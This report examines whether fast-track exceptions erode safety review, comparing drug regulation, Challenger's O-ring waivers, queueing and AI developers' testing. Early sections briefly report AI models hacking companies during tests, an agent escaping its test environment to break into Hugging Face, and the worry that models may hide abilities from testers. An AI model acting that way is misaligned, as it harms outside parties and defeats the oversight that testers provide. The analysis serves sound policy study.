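# Do fast-track exceptions wear down AI safety review?

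## Safety reviews, their exceptions and what counts as erosion

A safety review is a check that a product must pass before its maker may release it or its buyers may use it. Regulators review new drugs this way, companies review software before it goes onto their networks, and AI developers test their most capable models before release. Most review systems also have exceptions, which let a product skip some or all of the review, because some cases are urgent and others do not fit the rule. For example, a dying patient may want a drug that is still years from finishing its trials, or a hospital may depend on a scanner that cannot take the latest security update.

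A developer that gains by releasing early has a reason to ask for the faster route whenever it is available, and whoever granted it once will find it harder to refuse the next time. That pressure could turn a route meant for unusual cases into the normal one. The faster route could also stay rare, or bring useful products out sooner with little harm. Records can help show which of these happens.

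According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in late July 2026 that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, shortly after OpenAI reported that one of its agents (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described e-mails in which two employees had warned about poor monitoring during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. These accounts show commercial deadlines putting pressure on a review that the company itself runs. They don't prove that slower testing would have prevented the break-ins, and one hurried round of testing doesn't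 establish a trend.

### Who reviews an AI model, and who can refuse it

The review leads up to a deployment decision, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. Testers check whether the model could do serious harm, for instance by hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon. They also test safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that stops thieves from copying the model. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card (some companies say model card), a safety report released with the model. It sets out its standing promises about testing and safeguards in a frontier safety framework, a set of rules it writes for itself.

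The developer's own staff carry out most of a safety review. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders then gives advice, which can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. Senior leadership may accept or reject that advice. OpenAI announced separately that a board committee oversees the process and is briefed on the safety evaluations of major releases. Any refusal therefore comes from the company's leaders or its board.

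Other companies are often vaguer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

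Outside evaluators are organisations that a developer invites to test a model or check the developer's own tests. They can publish their findings within the limits of their agreement, but they cannot block a release, and they depend on the company for access. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed in November admitted staff from four organisations on narrower terms, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet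 exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Government testers also mostly depend on developers' consent. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out reading the scheme as a licensing or preclearance requirement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration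 finalised its testing framework in August but did not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a full review under the framework from a short one. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic.

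Governments can still intervene. The US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, a step that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions as an alternative to voluntary review. But such an order differs from a check that every model must pass before release.

The newest layer is a set of pledges on audits and internal controls, which six companies signed in a White House accord in September 2026. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to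 'monitor model safety'*).

### Types of exception

Exceptions differ mainly in what they give up. Some save time, some accept less evidence, and some remove the review altogether.

| Type | Example | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Expedited review:** the same review in less time | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a priority drug in six months instead of ten. | Time |
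| **Provisional approval:** approval on partial evidence, with the rest owed later | The FDA lets a cancer drug onto the market because it shrinks tumours, and the maker must show later that patients benefit. | Evidence, until the maker supplies it |
| **Emergency authorisation:** temporary permission on a lower standard of evidence while a declared emergency lasts | In December 2020 the FDA allowed the use of Covid-19 vaccines that it had not yet fully approved. | Evidence, for the length of the emergency |
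| **Waiver:** an official decision to drop a requirement in a particular case | A hospital's security chief lets an old scanner run without a required update that would break it. | One requirement |
| **Exemption:** a category that the rule never covers | The European Union's AI Act leaves out models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. | The review |
| **Reclassification:** moving a case into a lower-risk category so that the review no longer applies | A developer labels a new model a minor update of one it has already tested, and skips the full tests. | The review |

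For drugs, expedited review is often the mildest of these exceptions, because the trials have ended and the reviewers read the same file faster. In AI testing, less time usually means less evidence, because people who look for ways to make a model misbehave will usually find more in six weeks than in one. A developer that shortens testing therefore loses evidence unless it adds enough testers or computing power to make up the difference.

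Provisional approval creates a follow-up duty, which is evidence or work that the developer must provide after approval, such as a further trial or a security fix. Emergency authorisations are temporary and often create follow-up duties too. A waiver creates no follow-up duty unless someone attaches a condition, but somebody has to sign it, so an auditor can count the waivers granted. Exemptions and reclassifications are the hardest to trace, because reviewers seldom keep a list of cases that never reached them.

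Some frontier safety frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which in effect lets a company grant itself a waiver from its own requirements because of what rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision left room to release a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

### Three signs of erosion

Erosion is a lasting loss of review. Frequent emergency authorisations during a pandemic do not count as erosion if ordinary review returns afterwards, and neither does a single waiver, even an unwise one.

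The most obvious sign of erosion is a rising share of decisions that go through the exception. A doubling in the number of waivers means little if applications have doubled too. The share can also rise because the mix of cases has changed. If drug companies turn to rare cancers, for which large trials are slow and a quicker route exists, a larger share of decisions will use that route even though the regulator has not become more lenient.

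Unmet follow-up duties are another sign of erosion. A company gets provisional approval for a medical product by promising to run a trial, the trial runs years late or never starts, and the product stays on sale to patients without the promised evidence. The same thing happens in computer security when a three-month permission to run unpatched software is still in force after three years.

The ordinary standard can also fall. Reviewers may ask for fewer tests, allow less time for them, accept more risk or replace a firm requirement with a vague one. This is the hardest sign to see, and it can hide a problem that would otherwise show up in the share of exceptions. Suppose a regulator decides 100 cases a year. Its full review includes eight weeks of testing, and its exception includes two. Forty applicants use the exception, so the average case gets 5.6 weeks. The regulator then cuts testing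 in the full review to three weeks, and only ten applicants still bother with the exception. The share of exceptions has dropped from 40% to 10%, which looks like a recovery, but the average case now gets 2.9 weeks of testing, about half as much as before.

Exceptions can also become more common while testing increases. If the same regulator had lengthened its full review to twelve weeks and driven 50 applicants to the exception, the share using it would have risen to 50% and average testing to seven weeks. So a count of exceptions means little without a record of what the ordinary review required at the time.

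That record is patchy for AI. Stelling and colleagues found that some company commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat when companies publish no log of changes. They favour stating the maximum acceptable risk, partly because any later change to a stated number is visible. Several of the frameworks instead measure risk relative to competitors. Under such rules, a whole industry could lower its standards together without any company needing to record an exception.

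Evidence against erosion has to meet the same tests. A flat or falling share of exceptions counts if the ordinary standard has not been loosened. So do follow-up trials that finish on schedule and temporary permissions that expire when they should. A refusal or delay that costs the developer money is especially informative because it shows that reviewers can withstand pressure when it is greatest, although companies also delay products for other reasons and may prefer to cite safety. Where nobody keeps a log, a lack of reported exceptions is poor evidence, because there could have been none or a great many.

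Reducing review does not always make people less safe. Dropping an expensive test may be sensible if it has found nothing in years of use, and a faster route may save more lives than the missing evidence would have. "Erosion" describes only what happens to the review, so judging whether people are worse off requires separate evidence about the products.

### What medicine and computer security can show about AI

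Medicine and computer security have long, countable records of decisions, which AI mostly lacks. The FDA has granted accelerated approvals, its main form of provisional approval, since 1992, and researchers can look up whether the later trials took place. Well-run security teams log each exception with an owner and an expiry date, so an auditor can see how many have stayed in place past that date. These records show how people behave when a quicker route is open and waiting is expensive. That behavior may carry over to AI, though the rates of missed trials and overdue exceptions probably will not.

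Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence before a developer releases a general-purpose model. A drug company that wants to skip a trial must ask the FDA, which leaves a record. An AI company can often rewrite its own framework instead, so lowered standards are the more likely form of erosion. The law is beginning to create some outside record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that European rules require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a release, and California requires large developers to publish their frameworks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such fines also give companies a motive to promise less in their frameworks.

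AI products also keep changing after release. A pill's chemistry stays the same from year to year, but a developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters within weeks, so a review can go out of date without anyone using an exception. Developers can also fix or withdraw a model far faster than a manufacturer can recall a device, at least while the model runs on their own computers. They cannot withdraw a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after publishing them.

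Release is also a less natural checkpoint for AI than for drugs. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model before or without public release, can already expose outsiders to harm. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face got out during a test. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which works badly if a first accident could be irreversible. They also warn that a model might hide dangerous abilities from its testers. A full review could then miss those abilities, a problem drug trials don't have because a drug can't deceive its testers.

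Finally, there are few AI releases to count. Suppose a company releases five major models a year and shortens one review in the first year and two in the second. The share of reviews shortened doubles from 20% to 40%, but chance alone could easily produce that change. Pooling companies gives larger numbers, but their frameworks define a full review differently, so what counts as an exception at one company may be ordinary practice at another.

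## Theories of why an exception becomes the usual route

There are too few AI releases for a count of exceptions to settle much by itself, so it helps to know what pattern to look for in the records. Four mechanisms could turn an exception into the usual route: competition, false reassurance from exceptions that went well, queues, and lopsided lobbying. Each should operate only under particular conditions. An opposing theory holds that exceptions keep a review strict because they allow awkward cases to be handled separately.

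### Competition between developers

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each must choose between a full review and a fast one. If both choose the full review, each earns 10. If both choose the fast one, each earns 7, because neither gets a lead and both run a higher risk of an accident. If only one chooses the fast review, it reaches customers first and earns 14, while the other earns 4.

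| One developer's earnings | Rival takes full review | Rival takes fast review |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes full review** | 10 | 4 |
| **Takes fast review** | 14 | 7 |

The fast review scores higher in both columns, so each developer should choose it whatever it expects the other to do. Both then get 7, though they would each get 10 if both took the full review. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless and both wish that everyone took the full review.

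With an expected penalty of 5 for using the fast route without good reason, going fast alone earns 9, less than the 10 from doing the full review. Going fast alongside a rival earns 2, less than the 4 from doing the full review. The full review is now the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if regulators catch one case in four, the fine has to be 20. A slightly smaller expected penalty of 3.5 would deter only one of the two developers. Rushing would still be better for a developer whose rival is careful (10.5 against 10), but not for one whose rival is already rushing (3.5 against 4). California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably far too small, given what a few weeks' lead with a major model could earn.

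Developers also face the same choice again at the next release. Suppose each can see what the other did, and would respond to one rushed release by rushing all of its own from then on. A developer that rushes first then gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later round. The full review survives if each developer values the next round at least four-sevenths as much as the present one. This arrangement fails if a developer thinks a single release will decide the market, or if nobody outside the company can tell how long it tested.

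*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a more general version for a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

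When μ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) and e (the enmity between teams) are both 1, two teams have a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling μ restores full safety with two teams, because skill then matters so much more than risk-taking that skimping on precautions gains little. Halving their enmity also restores full safety. If the two teams in the first case know their own capability, or each other's, the risk rises to two-thirds. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

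The model leaves out regulators, lawsuits and customers who prefer a careful supplier, any of which could impose the missing penalty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether liability and insurance could impose it on AI developers. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against catastrophe, and an accident at one developer would also damage the reputation of careful developers. An insurer could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make the insured less careful, and Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the scheme would need a carefully designed government mandate.

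Competition explains why developers want the fast route, but not why a reviewer would grant it. A drug regulator with the power to refuse can keep developers' demand from turning the exception into the usual route. At an AI company, the leaders who want the release usually also decide whether the review was good enough, so competitive pressure directly affects that decision.

### Learning the wrong lesson from success

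An organisation can drift the same way without competitors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as the process by which departures from safety rules become ingrained. Reviewers notice a departure from the standard, study it and accept it for stated reasons, and nothing goes wrong. They then compare the next, slightly larger departure with the one they last accepted instead of with the original standard.

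Challenger is the source case, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident documented it closely. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. By December 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall centre had accepted that they could not always count on the second ring as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so an official signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two people involved said the waiver's purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

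The joints then came back damaged more often. The commission's flight table lists erosion, soot or heat marks on the O-rings after two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15. In 1984 engineers calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A test ring had held with 0.095 inches missing, so they recorded no constraint on future launches. A ring that flew in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed.

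Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded in July 1985 with a "launch constraint", which required NASA to resolve the problem or explain why it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for every later flight, six in a row by January 1986. Mulloy testified that the test each time was whether the latest damage fell within NASA's "experience base". That base grew with every damaged ring recovered after a flight. The Presidential Commission found that the senior managers who approved Challenger's launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Challenger broke apart on that flight, killing all seven people aboard.

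In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that the criteria in flight reviews showed a "gradually decreasing strictness". He found the same pattern in the main engines. The original rule certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice that long without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the time at which it had found the earliest cracks. It then argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke. The ordinary standard itself had become weaker, so counting waivers would not have revealed the change.

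Feynman compared the reliance on past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan disagreed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and later flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. She called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". According to Astronomy's account of her work, NASA followed every prescribed procedure. If she is right, an auditor who checks only whether each exception has its paperwork will find nothing wrong.

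A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each launch under a waiver carries a 2% risk of serious failure. The chance that ten in a row go well is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If the risk is 0.5%, the chance is 95%. Ten clean launches are likely in either case, so they barely help distinguish the two risks. Someone who initially thought both risks equally likely should end up only 54% confident in the lower one, and would need about 150 clean launches to reach odds of ten to one in its favor. Feynman reported that shuttle engineers put the risk of losing a flight at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the engineers' figure, the chance of the 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster was still 79%.

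People can reasonably learn something from a good record. Ten clean launches are evidence against a 20% risk of failure per launch, since at that risk such a run would happen only about one time in nine. The theory holds only if people infer too much from a good record, so it should fail where that is hard to do. If failures are frequent and show up within days, people quickly correct a bad exception. A limit written down in advance also helps, provided that nobody may change it because of how the last flight went. So does treating a near miss as a partial failure, which experiments on near misses test directly. A damaged O-ring gave NASA far more information about the joint than the safe landing did.

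### Queues

Exceptions can also spread because the ordinary route is slow. Applicants who cannot tolerate the wait ask for the fast route, and if the same reviewers handle both, every fast case delays the ordinary ones. The longer wait then leads more applicants to ask for the fast route.

*Social Welfare and Price of Anarchy in Preemptive Priority Queues* (Chamberlain and Starobinski, 2020) gives formulas for queues in which people can pay to go ahead. If one reviewer needs a week per case on average, with many short cases and a few long ones, and is busy 80% of the time, cases in a single queue wait four weeks on average. The first applicant to buy priority saves 3.2 weeks. If everyone else has already bought it, the last applicant saves 16 weeks by buying it too, because otherwise they would wait behind every newcomer.

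Suppose applicants find the fast route's extra paperwork and justification as burdensome as five weeks of waiting. When fewer than 45% of them use it, the burden outweighs the time saved, and use falls towards zero. Above 45%, the reverse is true, and use climbs until everyone takes the fast route. They then wait four weeks on average, the same as if nobody had used it, despite the extra paperwork. If urgent cases can interrupt a review already under way, a stable mix of fast and ordinary applications is possible, but only when cases vary a great deal in length and the reviewer is not too busy.

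Spare capacity stops the spiral. If the same reviewer is busy only 40% of the time, even the last applicant to join the fast route saves less than half a week, so requiring a short form would keep almost everyone on the ordinary route. The spiral should also weaken where fast-route cases take less work, as they may under provisional approval, because each one then frees some of the reviewer's time, although evidence is lost as a result.

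English cancer clinics illustrate part of this. In 2000 the health service introduced a fast route that promised patients with suspected lung cancer a specialist appointment within two weeks. *Under utilisation of the 2-week wait initiative for lung cancer* (Lewis, Le Jeune and Baldwin, 2005) tracked referrals at one Nottingham hospital. Referrals rose from 286 in the year before the change to 404 two years later, while the share of patients who turned out to have cancer fell from 78% to 46%. Everyone on the fast route saw a specialist within two weeks, but by the second year only 61% of urgent patients referred by the older route did. The median wait for all patients rose from seven days to nine, even though the hospital had hired another consultant. Lewis and colleagues advised doctors to use the fast route for all urgent patients with suspected lung cancer, a reasonable response that is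 consistent with the theory.

Only 58% of patients used the fast route by then, so it had not replaced the ordinary one. New referral guidelines, which the hospital received at the same time, probably caused much of the increase. More than half of the patients without cancer needed a chest specialist anyway.

A fast track may also move the wait to a later stage instead of shortening it. *Effect of the UK government's 2-week target on waiting times* (Robinson, Bell and colleagues, 2003) compared waits for 5,750 women with breast cancer before and after a similar target. The median wait for a first appointment fell from 13.6 to 12.3 days, but the wait from that appointment to treatment rose from 21.4 to 24.1 days. The breast target has since expanded to cover women whose doctors do not initially suspect cancer, according to *Evaluating a novel patient pathway to manage symptomatic breast referrals*,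 so the urgent route now includes ordinary cases. In July 2022, clinics saw only 74% of patients within two weeks.

An outdated rule can push people to seek exceptions, just as a slow one can. *Dispensing Justice at DOE*, published in 1985 in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*, summarises research by the law professor Peter Schuck on how the US Department of Energy rationed petrol during the 1979 shortage. Each station's allocation depended on what it had bought in 1972, and stations whose business had changed since then had to apply for an exception. The backlog grew from 926 cases in January to nearly 10,000 by September. Faster review would have helped, but the department mainly needed to update the rule.

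### Who turns up to ask

Suppose a waiver is worth $20 million to one company and will cost a million people $30 each. The public loses $30 million, which is more than the company gains. The company will still send lawyers, while hardly anybody will take a day off work to protect $30. Often the people who would be harmed don't know who they are, because the harm is years away and will fall on a few people at random. The reviewer therefore hears in detail what delay would cost the company and very little about the harm that haste might cause. Each waiver granted then gives the next applicant a precedent to cite and gives the company that received it an advantage to defend.

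Exceptions have become common twice in United States fuel regulation. In the 1970s, small oil refiners won a series of special preferences from the Department of Energy. According to the *Regulation* summary, Schuck argued that these escaped political attention partly because officials granted them case by case instead of writing them into a rule. Today the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can excuse small refineries from a duty to supply renewable fuel. These are legally called exemptions, but the agency decides each petition separately, as with a waiver. In August 2025 it ruled on 175 petitions from 38 refineries, an average of more than four each, according to Frantz Ward's *D.C. Circuit Challenge to EPA's Small Refinery Exemption Decisions*. It decided another 16 in November (EPA, 2025). The refiners have sued because the agency refused most petitions or granted them only in part.

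Those refusals also fit the theory, because the losers here are organised. Biofuel makers lose a sale for every gallon that a refinery is excused from supplying. Growth Energy (2022), a trade association that represents 89 biofuel plants, filed comments supporting an EPA proposal to deny the petitions. Pressure for exceptions should therefore be less effective where an identifiable group is harmed by them and can see the decisions in time to object. AI has few such groups. When a company shortens its testing, its rivals are organised and attentive, but they may prefer to ask for the same treatment.

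### The case for having a way out

The opposing theory holds that official exceptions help preserve a rule, because no rule fits every case. A hospital that must either switch off a working scanner or break a security rule will probably break the rule, and will have a reason to hide it. If enough people are in that position, they will press for the rule's repeal. With an official exception, the few awkward cases are handled openly, somebody has to sign for them, and the rule can stay strict for everyone else.

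Leventhal (1969), in *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission*, put this into American law. A Chicago radio station had to stop broadcasting at sunset so that distant stations could reach rural listeners at night. It asked for a waiver and offered to aim its signal away from those listeners. The commission refused, largely because the plan would break the rules. Judge Leventhal replied that this is true of every request for a waiver, and sent the case back so that the commission could give proper reasons. In his view, a rule that ignores hardship is more likely to be undercut, and a "limited safety valve" allows officials to enforce it more rigorously.

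Leventhal's argument requires that applicants face a high hurdle and that officials follow a stated standard and give their reasons. He also wrote that an agency should not tolerate the "evisceration of a rule by waivers". He offered no data on whether agencies keep to these limits. The dissenting judge thought the commission had already looked hard enough, and pointed to the station's own figures, which put more than two million people in the area where its signal would interfere with reception.

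Exceptions can also keep a bad rule in place by reducing the pressure to change it. Schuck suggested that relief for small refiners was a "perverse safety valve" because it may have eased the pressure on Congress to settle on a proper policy. But he also found the opposite effect when the exceptions office ordered the oil company Sohio to pay $14 million into a special account, mainly to push the department to fix an Alaskan oil subsidy. The department wrote a new rule two months later. An AI company that has promised to stop work under certain conditions, with no exceptions, may delete the promise when those conditions approach. Anthropic has dropped a commitment to pause, but it is hard to know whether a narrower exception would have preserved it.

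Exceptions may also improve the review of difficult cases. Suppose reviewers have 400 weeks a year for 100 products and spend four weeks on each. If 70 of the products are routine and need only two weeks each, the reviewers can spend almost nine weeks on each of the other 30. Queueing theory gives this some support. *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue* (Haviv and Ravner, 2015) presents a pricing scheme under which customers sort themselves by how much delay costs them and how long they take to serve, which makes the whole queue more efficient. Sorting is harder for safety reviewers, because the amount an applicant will pay for speed shows how much the applicant wants it, and the riskiest product may be the one its maker is most eager to sell. Triage therefore works only if reviewers select routine cases by risk and can identify them before reviewing them.

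Finally, delay can also kill people. Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people. Approving it a year early saves 700 lives on average. The people who die waiting are as dispersed as those whom a bad drug harms, and are usually harder to identify, since nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved. Regulators can expect a public inquiry if they approve a dangerous drug, but usually not if they delay a good one for a year. On this view, lobbying for speed corrects a bias towards caution. The calculation depends heavily on the worst case, though, and people disagree about how bad that is for AI models. If the drug had a 10% chance of killing 20,000 people instead, early approval would lose 1,100 lives on average.

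### What each theory predicts

All four mechanisms would send more cases through the exception, so a rising share cannot show which of them is at work. They differ in when the rise should come and what should stop it. The safety-valve theory predicts that the share will level off and that closing the exception will do harm. Several mechanisms may operate together. For example, a developer could cut testing because a rival is about to launch, and justify the cut by pointing out that the last shortened test did no damage.

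| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | Developers shorten reviews around rivals' launches, and stop when unjustified use becomes costly. | Developers with close rivals use exceptions no more than those without, or penalties change nothing. |
| **Learning from uneventful exceptions** | Reviewers cite earlier exceptions as grounds for new ones, each a little wider, until an accident interrupts the trend. | Reviewers keep to the original limit after a long clean run, or tighten it after near misses. |
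| **Congestion** | Use of the fast route follows the backlog, and falls when the agency hires reviewers or updates the rule. | Use keeps rising after the ordinary route speeds up. |
| **Organised demand** | Exceptions go mostly to repeat applicants, and grow fastest where decisions are private and the losers scattered. | Reviewers refuse well-organised applicants although nobody has turned up to oppose them. |
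| **Safety valve** | Exceptions stay a small, steady share and follow-up work arrives on time. Closing the route leads to evasion, relabelling or repeal. | The share keeps climbing, or officials close the route and people comply with little harm. |

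## Experiments and natural experiments on deadlines and near misses

To test whether haste damages a review, researchers would ideally give the same cases to two groups of reviewers, allow one group half the time, and count the mistakes. Regulators can't easily do this with real drugs, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the case, such as a calendar date or a pay-grade rule, changes how much time the reviewer has. They have found these at drug regulators and at the US patent office. Near misses are easier to study in a laboratory, because the researcher can invent the accident.

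### Drug approvals just before a legal deadline

Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let it charge drug companies fees, and in exchange required it to finish 90% of its reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for other drugs, and Congress cut the 12 months to ten in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

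The deadlines clearly affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) traced the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the new law, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals of drugs submitted before the law show no peak at six months. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved with it, which is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

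It is much less clear whether safety suffered. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or gained a new boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind of label warning, against 3% of other drugs. The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but complained that the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch". He published new figures, in which 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had these safety problems, against 5% of 226 others.

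The gap remained after the correction, but it depends on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. By a simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly two to 18 percentage points, so a few disputed warnings could change the size of the gap considerably.

In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the company's experience, the year of submission, priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

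| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form leaves the market | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

FDA staff Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaned data and extra controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Some of the same staff then ran a separate study on the FDA's internal database. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) covered 219 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons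 and 30 gained boxed warnings. According to Mezher's summary in *FDA Officials* (2017), how close to its target date the FDA approved a drug did not predict either outcome.

These critics had the agency's records, but they also had an interest in clearing it of blame. With so few withdrawals and warnings, a study could easily miss a moderate effect, so their result doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless.

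Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), who were not part of this dispute, found the link again in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. Near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). The study had more events to count, 123 in all, because it included the FDA's safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. About half of its events were therefore milder than those in the FDA staff's study, which may help explain the different results.

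The main doubt about all the positive results is that nobody assigned drugs to the deadline at random. Suppose reviewers approve an easy drug in month seven and argue about a borderline one until month ten. The borderline drugs will pile up at the deadline and turn out worse, even if no one rushed. Downing and colleagues also found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, which fits this explanation. If a short review were dangerous in itself, those drugs should have done badly, but they were probably the clear cases. However, the comparison group in the 2012 study also included drugs that overran their deadlines, presumably among the hardest cases, and it still had a better record than the drugs approved at the deadline.

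Some evidence suggests how rushing could do damage. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that the deadlines led them to hurry the final wording of drug labels, which tell doctors about safe doses and dangerous combinations. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before a committee of outside advisers. For drugs in the last two months before a deadline, the pattern was weaker and statistically significant in only one of their two models.

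The fall in outside advice looks like a drop in the ordinary standard of review, which is one sign of erosion. But the FDA's drug centre more than doubled its staff between 1981 and 2005, partly with the new fees, so the effort put into reviews did not fall in every respect. The pressure also did not keep growing, since the agency began to follow the deadlines less strictly in 2008. Because the deadlines covered nearly every new drug, they can show how hurry affects decisions, but not whether a special fast route attracts more and more applicants.

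### Drug approvals before the holidays

A holiday makes a better natural experiment than a legal deadline because its date doesn't depend on how difficult the drug is to review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug applications from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 approvals from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also bunched in the last third of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

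No formal target explains this, because the countries set different time limits for review and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before a break.

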